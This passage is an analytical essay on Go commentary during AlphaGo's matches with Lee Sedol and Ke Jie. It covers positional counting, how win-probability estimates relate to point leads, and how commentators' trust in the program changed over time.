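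## Who is ahead: counting points and estimating the chance of winning

In game four, AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed too high for eight moves, and it lost. In games two and five, the commentators struggled to say who was ahead and kept changing their minds. AlphaGo won both. Commentators judge a position mainly by counting points, which is reliable near the end of a game but much less so in the middle, when players need it most.

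### How a professional counts a position

Players count because the count affects what they play next. A professional who answered readers' questions for Pandanet, a Japanese Go server, said that professionals assess the position whenever they have to choose between moves. If they are winning, they try to simplify the game, and if they are behind, they pick a move that complicates it. A player who counts wrongly may therefore choose the wrong kind of move.

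Counting starts with the territory each side is sure to keep. A poster in the forum thread *Hard to learn counting territory correctly* recommends counting by twos and counting a dead enemy stone as two points, one for the stone and one for the point it leaves empty. The Chinese rules used in Seoul also give a point for every living stone. But because the players take turns, they have played about the same number of stones, so territory plus captured stones gives almost the same margin. White then gets 7.5 points of komi.

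Frameworks are harder to count, because the right value lies somewhere between the whole area and nothing. Robert Jasiek, who writes books on judging positions, imagines the opponent pushing in from outside as far as possible without starting a fight, with the owner answering peacefully, and counts what is left. He stops there because a deeper invasion would start a fight, and nobody can count the result until the fight is over. The thread's simpler advice for beginners is to give each player half of whatever is unsettled.

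The count also has to allow for whose turn it is. In one example from *Go endgame values with area counting* (2025), Black gets 4 points from a small fight by moving first, and White gets 14 by moving first. The two results differ by 18 points, so a counter who values the unplayed fight at the midpoint should add 9 points for whoever is about to play there. On an empty board the turn is worth about seven points, which komi roughly offsets. Spight, in *How is your positional judgement?*, estimates that Black loses about 14 points by passing on the first move, twice as much, because Black loses the advantage of moving first and White gains it. Near the end a turn may be worth a point or less.

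Suppose it is Black's turn. Black has 48 points of secure territory, and White has 30 plus a framework. The commentator thinks the framework will become about 18 points if White plays there first and 10 if Black does, so its middle value is 14 and Black's turn is worth 4. But the 14 is a guess, and the true middle value could easily be 8 or 20.

| | Small framework | Middle guess | Large framework |
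|---|---|---|---|
| Black's secure territory | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| White's secure territory | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Komi | −7.5 | −7.5 | −7.5 |
| White's framework | −8 | −14 | −20 |
| Black's turn | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Black's lead | 6.5 | 0.5 | −5.5 |

The commentator estimates that Black leads by half a point, but a six-point mistake about one area could mean that either player is comfortably ahead. Two professionals could agree on every secure point and still disagree about who is ahead, and one professional could change their mind after a single exchange in the centre. Territory counted as secure may also not be entirely secure if a group around it turns out to be weak.

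After watching Redmond's live coverage of the match, jumapari wrote in *Counting*, a question on a Go forum, that they could not believe books claiming a professional can tell in a split second how many points each side can expect. The books may be right about the settled parts of the board, which a professional can count very quickly, but in the middle of a game most of the disagreement is about the unsettled parts.

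### From a lead to a chance of winning

AlphaGo's search returned a single number, the chance of winning, which didn't show the margin. Commentators estimated the margin by counting points. To convert that margin into a chance of winning, we also need to know how far off the count is likely to be.

If the errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of s points, then

chance of winning = Φ(lead / s),

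where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. This simplifies real Go, but it shows why the same lead can mean very different things. A lead of 2.5 points gives these chances:

| Typical error in the count | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 60% |
| 6 points | 66% |
| 2 points | 89% |
| 1 point | 99% |

Using the formula to convert a chance of winning into a lead also requires knowing the typical error. A 92 per cent chance of winning corresponds to a lead of about 2.8 points if the typical error is 2 points, and about 8.4 points if it is 6. Even a commentator who had seen AlphaGo's estimate could not have worked out the score from it alone.

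The size of the error also depends on who is judging the position. That may be why Redmond called game one "very close" while Hassabis was sure of winning it. Strong engines can give one side a very high chance of winning very early in the game. According to another poster in Spight's thread, ELF, an engine developed at Facebook, gives White more than a 98.5 per cent chance of winning if Black passes on the first move. The pass loses 14 points, but few people would be that certain of the result with the board still empty.

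### The second half of game two

Game two stayed close for a long time after move 37, the shoulder hit on the fifth line, and professionals disagreed about the game even after it ended. Around move 150, Kim Myungwan had still seen no clear mistake by Lee. Regan's *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* cites an expert commentary that has Lee ahead for several stretches after move 37. Yoo Changhyuk, quoted by Google after the game, thought Lee had played safely until the endgame and then lost because of mistakes in overtime.

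Kim's and Yoo's views are compatible. If Lee had made no real mistake by move 150 and then went wrong with a minute for each move, overtime would explain his defeat. But neither view fits AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning, which Hassabis said had been high since about the midway point. If that estimate was right, Lee was already losing when he made his errors in overtime, though they may have made his defeat larger.

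Lee's own account is closer to the program's estimate. The American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) quotes him as calling the game "a very clear loss on my part" and saying he had never felt ahead. He did not blame the loss on overtime, though that was the obvious excuse.

A player can fall well behind without making a noticeable mistake. Even strong players lose a fraction of a point on an average move. If one player loses 0.1 points more per move than the other, the difference after 75 moves each is 7.5 points, as much as komi. Kim may have been right that Lee had made no clear error, but Lee's position could still have been lost.

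Redmond's rest-day interview with the American Go E-Journal shows how hard the middle game was to judge. He thought Lee had good chances until then, but later, when giving Lee advice for game three, he said Lee had entered the middle game of both games "in a fairly difficult position". Both descriptions would fit if he was remembering a position that was only slightly worse for Lee.

He also said that Lee had taken territory early and let AlphaGo move around the board and take the initiative. Counting is least reliable in this kind of game, because Lee's points were easy to see and AlphaGo's advantage lay in areas that nobody owned yet.

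Late in the game AlphaGo also gave up points it could have kept. Kierulf noticed that when Lee's move 166 threatened AlphaGo's territory at the top, AlphaGo secured points in the centre instead. Irpan reported that many commentators called one such late concession a mistake, but he took it as a sign that AlphaGo estimated it was winning. Anyone who followed only the territory at the top would have seen AlphaGo's lead shrinking.

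Nobody knows the exact size of that lead at the end, because Lee resigned. The British Go Association's same-day report, *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016), puts it at a few points. The association's longer report on the whole match describes the game as very even throughout, but puts Lee more than ten points behind when he resigned. If the same-day report is right, the commentators' count was only slightly off. If Lee was more than ten points behind, either they had missed something large or he fell far behind very late.

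### How the commentators' doubts reached DeepMind

The live commentary made AlphaGo's own team less confident, even though the team had more information than the commentators. According to the British Go Association's record of the press conference, Hassabis said the team "weren't that confident towards the end of the game" because the professional commentators kept changing their minds, although AlphaGo's estimate was climbing.

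They had some reason to. AlphaGo had beaten a top player only once, the day before, and its estimate had no long record against players that strong. If a 9-dan professional had shown a clear sequence that saved White, the team would have been right to worry, since AlphaGo could miss such a sequence, as game four showed three days later.

But when commentators kept changing their minds about who was ahead, their wavering was good evidence that the game was close and poor evidence that AlphaGo was wrong about who would win. In the invented example above, the count moves between the players because the typical error is much larger than the lead, and it would also do so if Black were really three points ahead.

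### Game five: the corner

Lee asked to play Black in the last game. According to *Game 5*, the commentary by Fan, Gu and Zhou, he had won with White, the colour that AlphaGo's data favoured, and wanted to show that he could also win with Black. The American Go E-Journal quotes Redmond on the rest day as expecting Lee to try the amashi strategy from game four again, this time with Black. Lee did, and this was the commentators' clearest success in the game, although Redmond was predicting the play of a person he knew well.

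The trouble came from a fight in the bottom right. AlphaGo had given up three stones there by move 22, and through move 25 Black seemed to have a great deal of territory. Nie Weiping, a famous Chinese 9-dan, disagreed. He imagined removing four white stones and four black stones that roughly cancelled out, and found the remaining black stones crowded and inefficient. By then, AlphaGo's estimate also slightly favoured White.

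At move 43 Lee pushed against White's stones, which left his own group with fewer empty points next to it. AlphaGo cut at N6 with move 48, and Lee tried to capture everything. Fan and colleagues think compromising after move 50 would have been safer for Lee but would have lost him at least ten points. By move 57 many live commentators had found a strong continuation for White, which was to connect the cutting stones so that Black could not kill them. AlphaGo instead played at T7 with move 58, Lee answered at Q4, and the white group died.

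The British Go Association's report calls this a clear mistake. Redmond thought it was probably worth only about five points and not fatal. Garlock, who had watched AlphaGo fall apart two days earlier, kept asking him whether it was about to happen again, according to Irpan. BuzzFeed News' *Why It's A Good Thing That A Machine Just Beat A Human* reported that Hassabis said AlphaGo had stumbled against a tesuji, a clever local move.

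In the statement Google published, Redmond places the apparent mistake at move 48 and compares it with AlphaGo's error in the middle of the board in game four. If Lee's tesuji refuted the attack, the cut was a mistake and AlphaGo should have left the corner alone. Fan and colleagues conclude instead that the cut was working and that move 58 lost the gain. Their account is more convincing, since they had months to look for a defence for Black and the September commentary shows the sequences. It also means that the live commentators who found the connection had read the corner better than AlphaGo did.

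The two accounts also lead to different estimates of the loss. Redmond's five points are probably the loss compared with not starting the fight, because Black already held most of that corner. Compared with connecting, the loss must have been much larger, since Fan writes that the game would have been "decided on the spot" if White's stones had got out. An error can lose five points by one measure and thirty by another without anyone having miscounted. Redmond was still right that the error wasn't fatal, because he was judging the position that remained, and White could play on from there.

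### Was it creative?

Google's report of the game left open the possibility that the odd move was "a creative and effective new move". This idea has some merit. Dead stones can still be useful, because the opponent has to spend moves on keeping them dead. At move 60 AlphaGo, playing White, attached a stone to Black's position at the top. Fan and colleagues explain that the attachment would have failed earlier, but that Black's best answer no longer worked because White could use the resulting threats to bring the dead stones back to life along the edge of the board. By move 68, White had gained a lot and shut Black into the corner.

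Later professional play suggests that the sacrifice had some value. Uberdude, in *11th Chunlan Cup*, describes a game in which Mi Yuting, playing Black, repeated this opening against Park Junghwan. Before capturing in the corner, Mi exchanged S10 for R11 on the right side, which made AlphaGo's later squeeze less effective. A professional would be unlikely to prepare against a sequence that gained White nothing. Another poster there reported that two Korean Go news services had judged the opening a success for White, but that Park then failed to use his strong outside stones well and Black ended up comfortable. Park had AlphaGo's game to study and still found White's advantage hard to turn into points.

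White got something back for the dead stones, which makes move 58 a smaller mistake, but connecting was still better. Fan and colleagues write that AlphaGo may have missed the chance to finish the game. The forum posters also argued about whether the program had meant to prepare the attachment at the top. Uberdude wondered if AlphaGo had seen Mi's S10 coming and squeezed first to prevent it, while macelee, an amateur 5-dan, thought it highly unlikely that a program could plan such a thing. AlphaGo did not need a plan, since its search would have credited move 58 with any good continuation it reached, but nobody outside DeepMind could check whether it had reached this one.

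AlphaGo's estimate barely moved when the group died, but that doesn't settle the question. If the search had rated the connection as a winning move, the estimate would have jumped before move 58 and fallen after it, so the search probably missed the connection or did not rate it highly.

These judgements of the corner come from people and from AlphaGo itself, so analysis by an independent engine would help a great deal. It could compare move 58 with the connection to measure the loss on Fan's account, and compare the cut at move 48 with the best move elsewhere to test Redmond's figure of five points.

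### Counting the board at move 68

The position after the corner fight is a good test of live counting because Jasiek sent a full worked count of it to a computer Go mailing list. His figures below are for the position after a forcing sequence that White could play on the right.

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Lower right | 40 | |
| Upper right corner | 11 | |
| Upper left | 9 | |
| Framework from the top to the right side | | 37.5 |
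| Lower left | | 10 |
| Captured stones (difference) | 2 | |
| Komi | | 7.5 |
| Total | 62 | 55 |

Black is seven points ahead on this count and moves next, but Jasiek concluded that White was winning. The 37.5 points are what White keeps after Black has peacefully reduced the framework as far as possible. A large area in the centre and on the left still belonged to nobody, and White was much stronger around it. Jasiek thought it reasonable to assume that White would gain more than seven extra points there, and predicted a narrow win. He mentions that Kim, presumably Kim Myungwan, expected a larger margin.

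Whether White can win from seven points behind is a judgement about the future, and people would judge it differently. John Fairbairn, who has written widely on Japanese Go, doubted in the discussion of Jasiek's count that a Japanese professional would count so exactly. He thought a professional would cancel out areas of similar value, notice that Black's confirmed territory was clearly bigger, and then look at who was stronger in the centre. He believed most professionals would prefer White. They would probably give White no points for the lower left. Without those ten points, Black's counted lead grows from seven points to 17, and White's strength has to outweigh it.

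Both men already knew that AlphaGo had won. Another poster in the same discussion had shown the position to his wife, an ikebana teacher and a weak Go player, and in less than a minute she said that White was better. This proves very little, but it suggests that White's position looked good to someone who wasn't counting points.

AlphaGo's estimate had passed 70 per cent by move 68. This is better evidence about the position than the steady estimate around move 58, because the stones were already on the board and the later estimate no longer depended on whether the program had overlooked the connection.

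### The swings and the finish

Lee seems to have trusted the captured stones, and Fan explains Lee's cautious move 79 that way. According to AlphaGo's analysis, running out into the centre was better and would have left the result uncertain. If Fan is right, Lee missed his best chance because he misjudged the count, as did many of the people watching.

From then on the human accounts and AlphaGo's figures move apart.

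| After move | AlphaGo's chance of winning | What people said |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | barely changed from before | AlphaGo had made a clear mistake, worth about five points |
| 68 | over 70% | Black leads on settled territory, White has the better prospects |
| 80 | 76% | |
| 90 | 84% | |
| 106 | 86% | |
| 144 | 92% | Lee's move 143 was too passive |

The British Go Association's report says Lee invaded the bottom left corner after his group had been squeezed down to two eyes. He gained little and was "still struggling albeit a little ahead". This was probably the invasion that began at move 107, when AlphaGo estimated White's chance of winning at 86 per cent. The report says the struggle then went to and fro until Lee missed a chance to use a cut and seemed to lose points on the left. Google also wrote that commentators went back and forth about who was ahead. Redmond said it was hard to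 tell when AlphaGo was ahead or behind.

An 86 per cent chance of winning is consistent with a close game, as the arithmetic above shows, but it is harder to reconcile with Lee being a little ahead. Either the commentators gave too little weight to White's centre, as they had to White's prospects in game one, or AlphaGo overestimated its chances again. The figures for the ending favour the first explanation. AlphaGo's estimate kept rising through moves it had not chosen, including several of Lee's that Fan and colleagues criticise, and Black was still a few points short after the last large exchange at move 180.

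Many commentators thought Lee should have played a wedge instead of move 143, and AlphaGo's analysis supported this, although White was winning either way. The commentators were better at comparing two moves in one area than at counting points across the whole board. Some also thought Lee's shoulder hit at move 69 went too deep into White's area, but AlphaGo would have played it too.

At one stage in the endgame AlphaGo was only half a point ahead, according to IT Pro's *AlphaGo emerges victorious in human vs AI Go battle*, so viewers could reasonably think that either player might still win. Fan and colleagues, writing about the position near move 144, also call the gap small, but say that AlphaGo's analysis of the endgame could be trusted. Lee resigned after move 280, about two and a half points behind.

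AlphaGo won both games in which its estimate and the commentators disagreed about the second half, but two games are too few to show that the estimate was accurate. If its true chance had been only 60 per cent each time, it would still have won both games 36 per cent of the time. Checking a 90 per cent estimate would require collecting many positions with that estimate and counting how often AlphaGo won. Any assessment of the estimates should also include game four, in which the estimate was about 70 per cent when AlphaGo played the losing move. The two games also do not show that commentators always overrate the side with visible territory, since Lee won game four with a territorial strategy.

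After game five, Hassabis described the game as the commentators had seen it. Fortune (2016) quotes his tweet, which called it mind-blowing to come back from the "initial big mistake". According to DW, he told reporters that it "seemed" AlphaGo had made quite a big mistake early on, and in the British Go Association's record he credits that judgment to the commentators. The figures in DeepMind's own commentary show no comeback, because AlphaGo's estimate favoured White at every point for which Fan gives a number.

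## How commentators' assumptions about AlphaGo changed

Commentators' beliefs about AlphaGo's strength partly determined whether they called an odd move a blunder or looked for a hidden purpose. Many professionals began the Seoul match believing that AlphaGo was weaker than Lee Sedol and had gaps he could exploit. When it played Ke Jie in Wuzhen 14 months later, they expected it to win and looked for the reasons behind its surprising moves. The new assumption was closer to the truth, but it could also lead them to overlook real errors.

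### What an objection is worth

Suppose a commentator objects to 80 per cent of a player's bad moves and 10 per cent of the good ones. How often the objections are right depends on how often the player makes bad moves. The table shows 1,000 moves by each of two players, one whose moves are bad 20 per cent of the time and one whose moves are bad 2 per cent of the time. All the figures are invented.

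| | Weaker player | Stronger player |
|---|---|---|
| Bad moves | 200 | 20 |
| Good moves | 800 | 980 |
| Objections to bad moves | 160 | 16 |
| Objections to good moves | 80 | 98 |
| Share of objections that are right | 67% | 14% |

The commentator is equally skilled in both columns, but their objections are less reliable for the stronger player because that player makes so few bad moves. Someone who had learned from years of human games to trust this commentator would be wrong to trust their objections to AlphaGo's moves as much.

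Commentators probably objected to more than 10 per cent of AlphaGo's good moves, because the program often played good moves that professionals rarely see. If the commentator in the table objected to 30 per cent of the stronger player's good moves, only about 5 per cent of the objections would be right. But ignoring every objection would also lead to errors, since the commentator in the table correctly objects to 16 of the stronger player's 20 bad moves.

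### Low expectations in Seoul

Professionals formed their first opinion of AlphaGo from its five games against Fan Hui. Redmond found its openings too orthodox. A poster in the game-two sequel to Charlie's thread recalled Kim Myungwan pointing out that it made poor use of *aji*, the possibilities left in a position after a fight there seems finished. Both may have been right about those games, but the program improved so much over the next five months that their criticisms were out of date by March. David Silver said in 2017 that the version that played Lee could give the October version a three-stone head start, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Master/AlphaGo Commentaries* (2017), though he warned that handicaps between programs may not translate directly to people.

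The same version of AlphaGo played all five games, as one of its developers explained on DeepMind's broadcast of game two, but some people had expected it to learn as the match went on. After game one, Jiang Zhujiu told Zhu (2016), a reporter for the Chinese news site Phoenix, that he had thought the computer would not win until game five because it needed time to learn. Anyone who shared this assumption had reason to expect AlphaGo to play its worst in game one, and so to believe that its apparent mistakes were real.

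If Redmond guessed Lee's plan correctly, Lee's strange opening in game one rested on another assumption, that AlphaGo looked up stored opening moves as some game-playing programs do. An opponent can leave the stored lines early and force such a program to work without them. Redmond learned from the programmers that AlphaGo recognised patterns instead, so it didn't need an exact match with a game it had learned from. He told the American Go E-Journal that this was closer to human thinking than the usual programs' methods. By choosing an unfamiliar opening, Lee gave up the benefit of his own experience and took little away from AlphaGo. For game three, Redmond advised Lee to play an opening he knew well and not worry about whether AlphaGo knew it too.

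The database theory was partly right. A program that learns from examples can go badly wrong in positions unlike those examples, and AlphaGo's reply to Lee's wedge in game four may have been an example of this. But an unusual seventh move wasn't enough to cause such errors, because the fights that followed were still of a familiar kind.

After AlphaGo's second win, people began to reconsider moves they had dismissed. An Younggil suggested that a slack-looking move by AlphaGo might be a declaration of victory. In the game-two sequel to Charlie's thread, a strong amateur passed on doubts about a move AlphaGo had played in the upper left corner in game one. Another poster theorized that the move left Black with fewer ko threats and weakened Black's later moves on the left side. The poster wrote that AlphaGo was a genius if that was the plan, "or am I reading too much into it?" Redmond had expected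 a slightly different move in that corner and, as a third poster remembered, had not treated the difference as important.

### The rumour about ko

Neither of the first two games had included a real ko fight, although Lee was losing and a ko is a common way to complicate a game. Professionals also began to guess that AlphaGo was bad at ko, especially in complicated positions, according to the Wenhui Bao essay that had complained about the jeering during game one. On forums and blogs, the guess grew into a rumor that a secret agreement forbade ko.

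The suspicion had a technical basis. The essayist wrote that a ko makes the amount of calculation grow exponentially. Each recapture usually takes three moves, counting the threat and its answer, so a fight in which both sides have three threats can last 19 moves, spread across the whole board.

AlphaGo had already fought kos against Fan Hui, and Aja Huang denied that there was any agreement to avoid them. A professional published an explanation of why a ko would not have worked for Lee in game two. Kim Myungwan, who had wondered during the game whether Lee should have started a ko at the top, seems to have been less sure. Two games without a ko were weak evidence of an agreement, because to start one, a player needs a suitable position and enough threats to win it.

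### Game three

Lee Hajin told Chouard that Lee Sedol spent the night after game two reviewing both defeats with fellow Korean professionals. The commentators were also better informed by game three. According to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, DeepMind's broadcast of that game opened with a long interview in which a member of the AlphaGo team explained how AlphaGo had come to play move 37.

Lee had Black and returned to his attacking style. He built a framework and invited AlphaGo to approach his corner so he could attack the approaching stones. In the British Go Association's account, AlphaGo played too accurately for this to work and extended its position with an elephant move, a diagonal jump of two lines. Players often avoid that jump because the opponent can cut through the middle of it. The attack petered out, and Lee lost much of his framework.

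Lee still found a way to start a ko fight that would decide the game. Google described it as "all-or-nothing" in its press release, which appears in Platum's *AlphaGo Wins Third Game Against Lee Sedol* (2016). AlphaGo won the fight, and Lee resigned after move 176. He had used his two hours and two of his three overtime periods, while AlphaGo had eight and a half minutes left.

Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's developers, told Chouard, "Well, we've settled that one." Redmond said AlphaGo had been ready for the ko fights. The game showed that there was no secret agreement, since Lee had started a ko in front of a huge audience. It was weaker evidence of AlphaGo's skill at ko, because Lee may already have been far behind. Andrew Jackson, who had commented on the game for the American Go Association, told Chouard that Lee had lost by move 35, and a DeepMind scientist said that AlphaGo's own evaluation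 matched this. A player with a large lead can often win a ko fight, or survive losing one, without handling it perfectly.

The essayist in Wenhui Bao thought game four seemed to confirm the suspicion about complicated kos. But AlphaGo's mistake in that game was its reply to the wedge, so the loss is weak evidence about how it handled ko.

Jackson's verdict on game three is an unusual case of a commentator agreeing with the program about when a game was lost, although he gave it after the result was known. Redmond, by contrast, praised Lee's "strong opening", according to the American Go E-Journal, and the British Go Association reports that he thought no professional could have beaten Lee that day. It is hard to see how Lee's opening could have been strong if his position was lost by move 35. Redmond was speaking at a press conference where Lee had just apologised for his play, so Redmond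 may have been partly consoling him.

AlphaGo's three straight wins justified a large change of opinion. If the two players had been equally strong, AlphaGo would have had a one in eight chance of winning the first three games. With a 90 per cent chance of winning each game, its chance would have been 73 per cent, nearly six times as high. Lee Hyunwook, commentating in Korean, said that AlphaGo was stronger than anyone had expected. The day before AlphaGo lost for the first time in the match, Cho Hyeyeon, Jackson's partner on the American stream, told Chouard that it "seems like it knows everything".

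### Copying a move AlphaGo never played

By September 2016, Fan Hui was treating AlphaGo's departures from basic teaching very differently from how the commentators in Seoul had. In one of the self-play games he reviewed, White invaded elsewhere and left Black free to turn around the front of a row of two white stones, a point players learn early to value. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan asks whether the program could not understand this shape's importance, then writes that it "never ceases to amaze".

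The new respect for AlphaGo may have misled even Ke Jie, the strongest human player. He lost a game to Huang Yunsong, a 5-dan professional, after ignoring an invasion of his corner at move 11 to play elsewhere. A Chinese article said he had taken the idea from a video of AlphaGo playing itself. In *Ke Jie loss influenced by AlphaGo?*, xed_over quotes Aja Huang's reply on Facebook that AlphaGo had always blocked the invading stone and finished the corner sequence before playing elsewhere. Fan's video commentary had not shown the order of the moves, and Aja Huang thought Ke had received wrong information. Nobody in this exchange showed that move 11 lost the game.

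### The commentators in Wuzhen

In March 2016, Ke said that AlphaGo couldn't beat him. Around New Year, a new version called Master played 60 games against top professionals and lost none. After his first game in Wuzhen, Ke compared AlphaGo to "a god of Go". Redmond was far better prepared for this match than he had been in Seoul, when he knew only the games against Fan Hui. He and Garlock were reviewing the Master games on video, and their review of the 48th came out two days before the match. Redmond noticed that its first 24 moves were the same as in the 22nd.

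The English commentary team in Wuzhen also included Lee Hajin, the 1-dan professional Stephanie Yin, and Jackson. Kim Myungwan commented on at least the first game.

Chinese viewers had fewer ways to watch than in 2016. Fortune's *Google’s AlphaGo Just Beat the Top Chinese Go Master Again* (2017) reports that officials cut off live streams within mainland China and that the Mandarin broadcast ran on YouTube, which China blocks. *Chinese Fans Trash Blackout As Google AI Wins Again* (Martin, 2017) describes Chinese fans' anger at this. Professionals still explained the games. Gu Li commented on AlphaGo's game against the five-player team, and Tuo Jiaxi analyzed game two on the Fox Go Server, a Chinese site for online play.

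The professionals' reactions to AlphaGo's odd moves had changed. In game one, AlphaGo played a cut that shocked Ke, who said it "would never happen in a human-to-human Go match". He analysed it afterwards and found it very good, because it served two purposes at once. Yin said that AlphaGo's moves "completely overthrow the basic knowledge of Go" and called it a teacher for everyone. During the team game, Ke suggested a move for AlphaGo, and other professionals in the research room teased him until the program played it.

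Yin's remark went too far. Redmond thought AlphaGo was ahead from fairly early in game one, using ordinary positional judgement that would have been useless if the basic knowledge of Go no longer held. He was also more careful than Yin about the new moves, saying that one of Master's invasions, which Ke had copied, was among the hardest for professionals to understand, and that players had spent the past month or so working out their own interpretations of it.

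Some of AlphaGo's odd moves had no meaning. It began game two in the lower right corner, although by custom the first stone goes in the upper right as the player sees the board. CGTN's *World top weiqi player Ke Jie loses 2nd match against AlphaGo* reported that Chinese fans complained this was impolite. The board is symmetrical, so the choice made no difference to the game. Hassabis apologised and explained that AlphaGo doesn't distinguish up from down.

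### A loss by half a point

Ke played Black in game one and put his second stone on a 3-3 point. Hassabis and Silver (2017), in *AlphaGo's next move*, describe this move as rare among human players but a favourite of AlphaGo's. Ke lost by half a point, the smallest possible margin. TechNode's *The only surprise at today's AlphaGo match* (2017) reported that his loss surprised nobody, but that he did much better than people expected.

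Specialists didn't think the score meant Ke had nearly won. Kierulf tweeted that Ke never seemed to have a real chance. Uberdude, in *AlphaGo vs Ke Jie Game discussion*, wrote that AlphaGo had been further ahead and played a soft, safe endgame. 9to5Google's *Google DeepMind’s AlphaGo beats world best Ke Jie* gave general readers the same explanation, that AlphaGo plays for the likelier win rather than the bigger one. In Seoul, many commentators had counted such concessions as mistakes.

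If both giving away points and gaining them show that AlphaGo is winning, then no move can count against this explanation. In game one, though, Redmond had judged AlphaGo ahead long before it began giving up points. DeepZenGo, a version of the Japanese program Zen that uses neural networks, was also analysing the game on a Japanese video site. According to another poster in Uberdude's thread, its estimate favoured AlphaGo from the beginning, passed 80 per cent in the middle game and came close to 100 per cent at the end.

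Redmond was less accurate about one exchange. After thinking for only a few minutes, Ke attached a stone at L5, inside White's area at the bottom. He got the flexible position he seemed to want but had to give up two stones, a bigger loss than Redmond had first judged, according to Uberdude. Kim had said beforehand that losing them would be too damaging for Black, although the other variations Kim tried didn't look great either. It seemed to Uberdude that AlphaGo let Ke have what he wanted several times in this game because the result was good enough to win.

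### AlphaGo's verdict on Ke Jie

During the Seoul match, people asked whether human experts approved of AlphaGo's moves, but after game two in Wuzhen, DeepMind told reporters how AlphaGo had evaluated Ke's. According to 9to5Google, the program rated his first 50 moves as almost perfect. Hassabis called the first 100 the best that anyone had played against the Master version. CGTN quotes a technician as saying that AlphaGo agreed with all the moves up to roughly 50 stones, but its report then applies "perfectly" to the first 100, which is more than Hassabis said.

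"Perfect" here means that Ke's moves matched AlphaGo's choices. The comparison was useful because AlphaGo was the strongest player available, but it could have counted a move better than AlphaGo's own as a mistake. DeepMind also had a reason to praise Ke. The best independent support comes from DeepZenGo, which gave Ke up to a 60 per cent chance of winning early in the game and favoured AlphaGo only after the first 100 moves.

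Ke deferred to AlphaGo's judgment. He said he had felt very close to winning in the middle of the game, but that this "might not have been what AlphaGo was thinking". He then asked to play White again in game three, partly because he had seen AlphaGo's analysis, which gave White the better chances.

AlphaGo's estimate could indicate when Ke fell behind, but people still had to explain why. He had created seven unsettled groups and then fought a ko. According to a poster's summary in Uberdude's thread, Shi Yue, a Chinese 9-dan who reviewed the game with Ke, told Sina that Ke had miscounted the ko threats. Ke expected AlphaGo to play K7 at move 133, which would have left both sides with three threats. AlphaGo instead played K6, which gave it an extra threat at K10 and left Ke one short. AlphaGo ended the ko by connecting at move 137, giving up a great deal in the lower left but gaining more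 in the lower right.

This was a better test of AlphaGo's ko fighting than game three in Seoul, because the game had been close until shortly before the fight. It also shows that commentators were now looking for mistakes in Ke's play. Chinese professionals criticised the threat he chose at move 136 and thought a better one would have kept the game close. The poster Uberdude partly agreed but suspected that AlphaGo would have found a favourable way out anyway. Uberdude gave no sequence to support this, so the suspicion rested on AlphaGo's reputation.

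Redmond explained that Black needed to settle some stones on the left, and he showed the move he expected. AlphaGo instead settled them by sacrificing a stone in the upper left corner.

In game three, Ke revived stones in the upper left and took the lead in territory. But this gave AlphaGo the chance to take control of his group in the centre, and he resigned after 209 moves. Commentators who had seen Lee's large area in game one in Seoul had good reason to distrust such a lead.

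### How far to trust it

It was reasonable for commentators to start trusting AlphaGo over their own first impressions, especially after Master's 60 wins. But the version that played Lee made mistakes. It answered the wedge in game four wrongly, and in game five it probably missed the connection that would have saved its stones in the corner. Commentators who assumed that every AlphaGo move was good would have overlooked both mistakes.

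Redmond suggested where to look for such errors when he reviewed the November 2016 match in which Cho Chikun, a 9-dan professional, beat DeepZenGo 2–1. The American Go E-Journal's *Cho Chikun 9p defeats AI DeepZen 2-1; Michael Redmond’s Commentary* (2016) quotes him as saying that the program played well in open areas that even top professionals find hard to judge, but made local mistakes, which he considered characteristic of neural networks. He thought DeepZenGo was approaching the strength of the AlphaGo that had played Lee. His description fits the Seoul match well, since the commentators were least reliable about frameworks and the centre and did best when they could show a definite sequence, as Kim did with the refutation of the wedge.

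An objection deserves more weight when the commentator can show a sequence that refutes the move. Suppose a commentator objects only after finding such a sequence, and so catches only half of the bad moves but wrongly condemns just one good move in 200. For the stronger player in the table, this gives 10 correct objections and about 5 wrong ones. That makes 67 per cent of the objections correct, the same share as for the looser objections to the weaker player's moves.

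After game two in Wuzhen, Ke called AlphaGo "100 percent perfection". In December 2017 Redmond reviewed a game between Master, the version that played in Wuzhen, and AlphaGo Zero, a later DeepMind program that learned without any human games and usually beat Master. According to the American Go E-Journal, he liked the look of Master's stones floating in the centre but criticised one of its moves as the turning point of the game.

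## Commentary with an engine's verdict on the screen

DeepMind never gave players a copy of AlphaGo, but other developers soon built programs like it. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) dates the first one that professionals could learn from, Leela, to February 2017, and KataGo followed in 2019. These engines can estimate the chance of winning and recommend a move for any position within seconds. Korean Go channels show the engine's verdict on screen, so commentators now explain a game while both they and the audience can see the judgement of a stronger player.

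The gap in strength is very large. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, notes that no human has passed 3,900 on the Elo scale, which turns a difference between two ratings into a chance of winning. DeepMind reported 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero. By the usual formula,

weaker player's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(rating difference / 400)),

the best human would win about one game in 1,600. This is an extrapolation, because a rating that high can only come from games between programs. Handicap games are more direct evidence. The Chinese engine Fine Art wins about 90 per cent of its games against professionals who start two stones ahead, a lead worth 18 or 19 points, according to Lantz, in *go lives*. Engines have blind spots, but a commentator who contradicts one about the best move is usually wrong.

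### What Korean commentators say about the engine

In the forum thread *Why humans fail against AI*, Bill Spight compared a live win estimate to "having a scoreboard for go". Kwak's study, which recorded the BadukTV commentator's doubts about AI during game one in Seoul, examines how commentators talk with a win estimate beside them. It covers 609 Korean videos from 2016 to 2025, totaling about 1,900 hours, from two television channels, BadukTV and K-Baduk, and from individuals' YouTube channels. Lee Hyunwook and Cho Hyeyeon, who both commented on game three in Seoul, each run a YouTube channel of this kind.

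Kwak divides the decade into four periods. The first is the two months before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, and the second runs from the match to the end of 2017. Engines were spreading during the third, from 2018 to the end of 2020. In the fourth, from 2021 on, engine analysis was a routine part of commentary.

Software transcribed the videos, and keyword rules then picked out the sentences about AI. These were sentences that named AI or a particular engine, or that used terms from the engine's display, such as the graph, a win percentage or a lead of 1.6 points. The rules included statements about who was ahead and by how much only if nearby words linked them to the engine, because commentators also estimate the score themselves.

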